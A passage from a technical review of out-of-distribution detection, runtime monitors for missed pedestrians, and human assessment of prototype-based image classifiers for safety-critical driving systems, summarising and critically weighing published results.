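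Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021), in *OODformer*, used a vision transformer for this. For each class *c*, they calculated the mean *μ*_c of the training images' features and the covariance Σ_c, which describes how those features vary. The distance of a new image with features *f* from the class is

*D*_c = (*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that varies little within the class. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among pedestrians, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the distance for the first feature and 4 for the second. The detector flags an image as OOD if even the nearest class is too far away. Koner and colleagues also tested the ordinary softmax confidence as a score.

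They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ResNet, softmax | ResNet, distance | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 73.7% | 88.9% | 96.1% |

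Most of the improvement came from changing the network, and less from replacing confidence with distance. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that no score can recover a difference missing from the features.

The transformers had an advantage over the ResNets in the table because only the transformers were pre-trained on ImageNet before training on the CIFAR images. When Koner and colleagues similarly pre-trained ResNets, the best reached 90.1% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, still well below the transformer. But ImageNet covers many kinds of object, so some of the "unfamiliar" classes may not have been new to the pre-trained networks. The result is less convincing for objects that are also missing from ImageNet.

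In *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022), Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues examined how much such results depend on the details. They compared three ways to train a ResNet. Standard training rewards the correct label. Supervised contrastive training also draws the features of images with the same label together and pushes those of other images apart. Self-supervised contrastive training uses no labels and draws together the features of altered copies of the same image. The detector then measured how far a new image lay from the centre of each cluster of training images, using either the Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of features.

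Supervised contrastive training produced well-separated clusters, while the self-supervised clusters mostly overlapped, but good separation did not ensure good detection. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, self-supervised training worked best, with all the training images treated as a single cluster. With the two datasets reversed, standard training with cosine similarity worked best. Using one threshold for all clusters usually worked slightly better than using a separate threshold for each, even though the clusters varied in width by a factor of almost 2.5.

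Sinhamahapatra and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear winner and not even a solid trend". This is a problem for a safety case, because a developer who picks the best detector on one pair of datasets has little reason to expect it to be the best on the road. They recommended further studies with real medical, automotive and industrial images.

An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image to make a classifier confident about it. In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth, Roscher and colleagues (2023) remove such alterations with a diffusion model, a network trained to take noise out of images. They also combine an OOD detector with a second network whose resistance to small changes they can certify. On average, detection scores were about 13% higher than those of earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 5% higher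 on CIFAR-100, but certification takes more computing time because it requires many noisy copies of each image.

### Checking for people by their body parts

Neither a feature distance nor a confidence score is of much use for a pedestrian whom the detector has missed. Franziska Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Errors in Person Detection*, a paper that Roscher co-authored, look for the missing person in another way. A detector may fail to recognise a partly hidden person as a whole but still find a hand or a leg. Their monitor uses such findings to check the main detector:

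1. The main detector draws boxes around people and keeps those above a confidence threshold.
2. A body-part detector draws boxes around heads, torsos, hands, feet, and upper and lower arms and legs.
3. The monitor compares each body part with the person boxes. If too little of the part lies inside any of them, it warns that the main detector has missed a person there.
4. The monitor also checks each person box for body parts. If it finds none, it warns that the person may not exist.

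The baseline replaced the body-part detector with a second, independently trained detector for whole people, making it in effect a small ensemble. Another version used one network trained jointly on people and body parts. Franziska Schwaiger and colleagues trained three detector designs on DensePose, a dataset with labelled body parts, and evaluated them on 11,691 images from Microsoft's COCO collection and 2,971 from Pascal VOC.

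With the FCOS detector design, the main detector missed at least one person in 3,885 of the COCO images. Adding the second person detector led to correct warnings in only 373 of these images and false warnings in 55 others. The body-part detector led to correct warnings in 1,698 and false warnings in 495 others. The jointly trained network missed people in almost as many images, 3,834, but its monitor gave correct warnings in 1,982 of them and false warnings in 355 others. Two detectors that learn the same task seem to miss many of the same people, and it helps more to have the second one learn a different task.

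Franziska Schwaiger and colleagues scored the monitor by counting the missed people it located and subtracting the "ghost" body parts it reported where there was nobody. This score was up to 9 times the baseline's on COCO and up to 5 times on Pascal VOC. The paper's summary describes the benefit as a reduction in missed people by factors of up to 9, which is a broader claim than the detailed results support. Even the best version gave no warning in almost half of the COCO images with a missed person.

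Joint training also reduced false detections of people by up to 50% compared with training on whole people alone. The improvement came from the detector, since the monitor was poor at recognising false detections. In one COCO test of the jointly trained version, 9 of the monitor's warnings about false detections were correct and 18 were wrong. The researchers do not yet know whether training on additional classes other than body parts would have the same effect.

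The training data contained no person smaller than 2,247 pixels, roughly a 47-by-47 square. The evaluation used the same minimum, so the results may not hold for distant pedestrians, whom a fast car must detect early.

### Predicting that the detector will miss someone

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026), from two other Fraunhofer institutes, HHI and IOSB, addresses the same danger without body-part labels. Its monitor, KGFP, compares the internal features of a person detector, YOLOv8, with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images. Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP on images marked "safe" if YOLOv8 had found every person and "unsafe" if it had missed anyone. KGFP converts both sets of features into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. If the angle is too large, KGFP rejects the image, and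 the system can start its fallback.

On COCO, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people with every image accepted. It found 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted with its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. When three OOD detectors selected the images instead, the figure was only 65.1% to 65.5%. As Henne and colleagues had argued, OOD detection does not cover mistakes on familiar images, such as people missed because they are small or partly hidden. The comparison favours KGFP because it was trained on examples of failure and the OOD detectors were not. But a simpler monitor trained on the same labels, using DINO's features alone, reached only 69.1%.

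The percentages cannot be compared with those for the body-part monitor, because the detectors, the selection of images and the measures all differ. The body-part monitor shows where the missed person may be, so a car could brake for that spot, while KGFP rejects the whole image. The body-part monitor can also share one network with the main detector, whereas KGFP has to run DINO alongside YOLOv8. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this adds significant computation and leave measuring the delay to future work.

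They did test KGFP on much less familiar images, including sketches, paintings, tattoos and bad weather, without adjusting the threshold. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and novel images, but its results average 34.2% across the six novel categories, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. On cartoons, YOLOv8 still missed about four out of five people in the images that KGFP accepted as safe.

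## Can people judge an image classifier by the prototypes it learns?

Runtime monitors look for errors while a system is in use. Before release, a safety assessor also has to judge what a classifier has learned, which test accuracy does not reveal. *This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) cites the example of a network that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark on its training pictures of horses. Test pictures from the same source would carry the watermark too, so the network could pass its test and then miss a horse on the road.

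A heatmap can show which pixels influenced a trained network, but it comes from a separate calculation and may misrepresent how the network reached its decision. Prototype-based classifiers are meant to make the explanation part of the decision. They compare each new image with prototypes, which are learned examples that people can look at, usually patches of training images. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), by Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and two colleagues, including Roscher, examines whether these patches are clear enough to support an assessment.

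### How the classifiers decide

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, demonstrated on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a list of features for each of the 49 cells. Every species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. For each prototype *p*, the model finds the most similar cell *z* and calculates a score:

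score = max over all cells of log[(‖*z* − *p*‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*‖² + *ε*)]

The small constant *ε* keeps the score finite when the two lists are identical. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3. The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results for each species. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. Softmax then turns the totals into confidences.

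ProtoPNet learns its prototypes without labels for parts such as heads or wings. Training pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the image's species and pushes the image's cells away from the prototypes of other species. Each prototype is then replaced with the features of the nearest cell in the training images of its species, so that it corresponds to a real patch. To display the patch, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and cuts out the highest-scoring region.

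*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) presents ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each branching point, the model checks whether one prototype is present in the image, and the result determines which check comes next. Species share prototypes, so a tree needs only about a tenth as many as ProtoPNet.

Gautam and colleagues' Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) changes how ProtoPNet's prototypes are displayed, but not the model's decisions. It traces a similarity score back through the network's layers to the pixels that contributed to it. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet highlighted a corner containing both grass and a watermark, and PRP showed that the watermark text mattered.

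### Four requirements for a useful prototype

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues proposed that a prototype should show something a person can recognise, differ in meaning from the other prototypes, still match the same part when an image is rotated or rescaled, and be relevant to the task. For example, a wheel is relevant to identifying a car, but a pedestrian is not.

They trained the models on the bird photographs (CUB-200-2011) and on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 clearly different classes. ProtoPNet's accuracy was 75.9% on the birds and 97.0% on ImageNet-30, and ProtoTree's was 82.1% and 91.8%. Despite these respectable scores, many of the prototypes were hard to understand.

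One ProtoPNet prototype for the rusty blackbird showed the bird's neck. In the most similar test images, the best match was sometimes the neck and sometimes the eyes or beak. A snowmobile prototype appeared to show skis, but it matched wheels, tracks and even whole vehicles. PRP gave sharper pictures, but they didn't always make clear what a prototype represented. For the red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, PRP highlighted the beak, while the ProtoPNet patch showed the back of the head.

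Many ProtoPNet prototypes also repeated one another. Five of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird with a white neck, showed the neck. Three of the ten for the snowmobile showed skis, and another three showed background. ProtoTree had less repetition, but its shared prototypes often had little to do with the class at the end of the path. Someone who followed the path to "snowmobile" would have guessed an airplane until the last prototype, which contained snow.

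ProtoTree was more stable than ProtoPNet. When the researchers cropped a grebe photograph to the head, two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes came from other species. When they rotated it by 25 degrees, one of the three was a patch of background from another species. ProtoTree followed the same path each time. Training ProtoPNet with the kinds of image alterations used for ProtoTree did not help. The researchers suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes may be farther apart because there are fewer of them.

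### What 15 people made of the prototypes

The researchers had made these judgements by inspecting the prototypes themselves, so they also ran a study with 15 participants. They used ten ImageNet-30 classes, because judging bird species takes expertise. In the first experiment, a version of the game "Guess who?", participants saw a set of prototypes and had to name the class. In the second, they saw each prototype with its class and said whether it was useful and whether it was redundant.

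| Result | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the class | 98% | 55% |
| Prototypes found "totally useful" | 27% | 20% |
| Prototypes marked as non-redundant | 15% | 20.6% |

ProtoTree's low score in the guessing game partly results from its design, since most prototypes on a path do not belong to a single class. ProtoPNet's 98% is less impressive than it looks, because participants chose from only ten very different classes, and one patch showing a whole snowmobile is enough to identify the class, whatever the other nine show. This explains how people could name nearly every class while finding only about a quarter of the prototypes fully useful. The redundancy figures are hard to interpret because, as the researchers point out, participants may have marked a meaningless patch as non-redundant.

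An assessor needs to predict when the model will fail, and the guessing game does not test that. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, describe a larger study by Kim and colleagues that comes closer to testing it, with 50 participants per experiment. Participants who were given the explanations correctly predicted ProtoTree's output in 43% of cases when the model was right and 33% when it was wrong. They did little better with heatmaps. Kim and colleagues also warned that people tend to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation, which could make a poor explanation worse than none.

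### Why simple shapes did not solve the problem

Real photographs have cluttered backgrounds and no agreed list of parts, so Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also built artificial scenes from shapes such as cubes, cones and spheres. The first dataset had three classes, each with three shapes, some of which also appeared in the other classes. ProtoPNet still learned repeated prototypes and patches that mixed a cube with a cone. For one class, every prototype showed background, yet test accuracy remained high. ProtoTree identified one class by checking that two prototypes were absent, which ruled out the other two classes.

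The second dataset was simpler. Each class had two shapes, and no shape appeared in more than one class. A person would expect one prototype for each shape, but ProtoPNet's two prototypes for each class were alike. One shape was enough to identify the class, so training did not reward the model for learning the other. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in OOD detectors built from classifiers.

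The same weakness limits prototypes as a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained ProtoPNet on 150 of the bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype as an OOD score. The score separated pictures of house numbers from the familiar birds with an AUROC of 95.8%, but the AUROC for the 50 remaining bird species was only 69.1%. A detector can use distances between features without prototypes, but a prototype also gives a person an image patch to inspect when the detector accepts or rejects an input. That advantage depends on the patch showing what the model actually used.

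### Better displays and better prototypes

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, found that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree often display the wrong regions. Both enlarge a 7-by-7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and treat each cell as a small square, although a cell may depend on the entire photograph. The researchers deleted the pixels that each display method ranked as most important and measured how far the similarity score fell. PRP and another method that traces scores back to pixels identified influential pixels more faithfully than the enlarged grid. With these methods, many patches that had seemed to contain background turned out to be responses to the bird.

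Some of the background prototypes in the 2022 paper may therefore come from errors in how the prototypes were displayed. But an assessor sees only the display, so these errors would still make the models hard to judge. They also cannot explain why ProtoPNet matched a cropped grebe to other species.

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, changed the training instead. They illustrate the problem with cartoons in which a class contains either a sun or a dog. A model rewarded only for finding the class can use one prototype for both. PIP-Net first learns prototypes without class labels. The algorithm alters each image in two ways that a person would still consider similar, and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype:

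loss = −average of log(*z*′ · *z*″)

Here *z*′ and *z*″ are the probabilities of each prototype for the two versions of a patch. The loss is zero if both versions are assigned to the same prototype with certainty, and 0.69 if both are split evenly between the same two. A second term requires every prototype to appear in each batch of images, because the network could otherwise assign every patch to a single prototype.

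PIP-Net makes its final decision with a scoring sheet in which prototypes can only add evidence for a class. On the bird photographs, it was 84.3% accurate and used about four prototypes for the class it chose. Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best matches that show the same labelled body part. Purity was 93% for PIP-Net, 46% for ProtoPNet and 14% for ProtoTree. PIP-Net's purity was only 65% with the older ResNet as its underlying network, so part of the gain came from using a newer one.

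PIP-Net can decline to classify an image that contains no relevant prototype, because all its scores stay near zero. A PIP-Net model trained on pets, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar cat and dog pictures, accepted 0.9% of car pictures and 12.9% of bird pictures. Cars and birds are much easier to tell from pets than one bird species is from another, so these figures do not overturn the weak result on the 50 unseen species.

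Nauta and Seifert, who had worked on both ProtoTree and PIP-Net, placed the earlier tests within Co-12, a broader scheme of twelve properties. The rotated grebe, for example, tests continuity, which requires similar inputs to have similar explanations, and repeated necks reduce compactness. Other properties include whether the display is correct, the confidence reliable and the explanation relevant to its user. In one test they propose, people see several patches that match a prototype and one that does not, and try to pick out the mismatch. Their answers can be scored objectively, unlike opinions about whether a prototype seems useful.

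### User studies since 2025

People now find some prototypes fairly consistent. In *Tell me why* (2025), researchers examined 50 images for each prototype of a classifier built on a general-purpose vision model. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted one category. One prototype responded to text in the images, such as a signature, which is the kind of shortcut an assessor would want to find. But *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users often encounter PIP-Net prototypes with no clear meaning, despite the high purity scores.

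In *EPIC* (2025), participants saw an image with explanations for the model's two leading classes and could tell them apart better than chance. *ProDG* (2026) includes a similar task. *EPIC* separately tested whether people notice that the model is wrong, which is a different skill from matching an explanation to an image.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) includes the study closest to an assessor's job. The researchers added misleading patches to bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet on the photographs and asked users to remove the prototypes that relied on the patches. Of 1,509 prototypes, 27 were clearly faulty. A reviewer who checked 50 at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing none of the 27, so a model with readable prototypes can still have too many to review by sampling.

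Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on prototype-based models and found none that addressed the problems of using them safely in practice. Separate training runs can produce different prototypes, so an assessment of one model may not hold after retraining. Few studies test these models with experts on real tasks.

Roscher co-authored one of the exceptions, *Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (Sinhamahapatra, Shit and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds a penalty for repeated prototypes to a model that grades spinal fractures. One of two radiologists judged the model's prototypes relevant in 100% of the fracture cases, and the other in 84%.

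### Choosing the prototypes by hand

If a network's own prototypes are hard to name, a person can decide in advance what each should represent. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024), which Roscher co-authored, used this approach to locate unknown objects in whole scenes. Its method, PROWL, needs no training on road images. It takes its features from DINOv2, a later version of the DINO network that was trained on 142 million images.

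An expert first lists the classes that belong in the operational design domain. For roads, the researchers used 19 classes from Cityscapes, a dataset of city street scenes. They took between 5 and 20 labelled examples of each class and averaged DINOv2's features over the area of each object. Each average became a prototype. For every position in a new image, PROWL finds the most similar prototype and records the similarity *v*. It then calculates

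*w* = 1 − (*v* − *v*_min) / (*v*_max − *v*_min)

and marks the position as unknown if *w* exceeds a threshold, by default 0.55. If similarities in an image range from 0.2 to 0.9, a position with 0.7 gets a *w* of 0.29 and keeps its class. A position with 0.4 gets 0.71 and counts as unknown.

If the minimum and maximum come from the image itself, the position with the lowest similarity always gets a *w* of 1, even if the image shows an ordinary street. The researchers therefore added CutLER, a model that outlines foreground objects without naming them, so that PROWL can ignore stray patches of background. An outlined object counts as unknown if most of its area is marked unknown.

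They tested PROWL on real photographs of unusual objects (RoadAnomaly) and small road obstacles (RoadObstacle), and on street scenes with pasted-in objects (Fishyscapes Static). They also tried 20 Indian road scenes with objects such as animals, railway scenes with objects they had painted in, and photos taken from boats. The table gives the overlap between the detected and true areas of the unknown objects, as a share of their combined area. Maskomaly, a competing method, relies on a network trained with Cityscapes labels.

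| Test images | PROWL alone | PROWL with CutLER | Maskomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 38.5% | 75.2% | 46.9% |
| Fishyscapes Static | 39.4% | 64.8% | 24.0% |
| RoadObstacle | 6.8% | 49.2% | 9.3% |
| Indian roads | 26.5% | 56.0% | not tested |
| Railway | 8.0% | 83.3% | not tested |
| Maritime | 62.4% | 73.3% | not tested |

CutLER made the largest difference in the railway test, where PROWL without it marked trees and buildings as unknown because they were not among the six known classes. The maritime test was easier because everything except sea and sky counted as an obstacle.

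The lead over Maskomaly partly reflects the choice of a fixed threshold. On RoadAnomaly, PROWL with CutLER scored 75.3% on a measure that covers all thresholds, compared with 70.9% for Maskomaly and 79.8% for cDNP, another method trained with labels. The test sets are also small. The RoadAnomaly benchmark's organisers withhold the answers for its 100 test images and provide them for only 10 validation images.

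A person can check PROWL's list of classes much more easily than 2,000 learned patches, but the examples behind the list need checking too. In Cityscapes, the area labelled as road includes part of the camera car, with its Mercedes logo, so the prototype for "road" partly describes a car. An incomplete list causes false alarms, as the railway test showed. PROWL can also fail in dark images, where foreground objects are hard to see. If CutLER does not outline an object, the combined system has nothing to mark as unknown.
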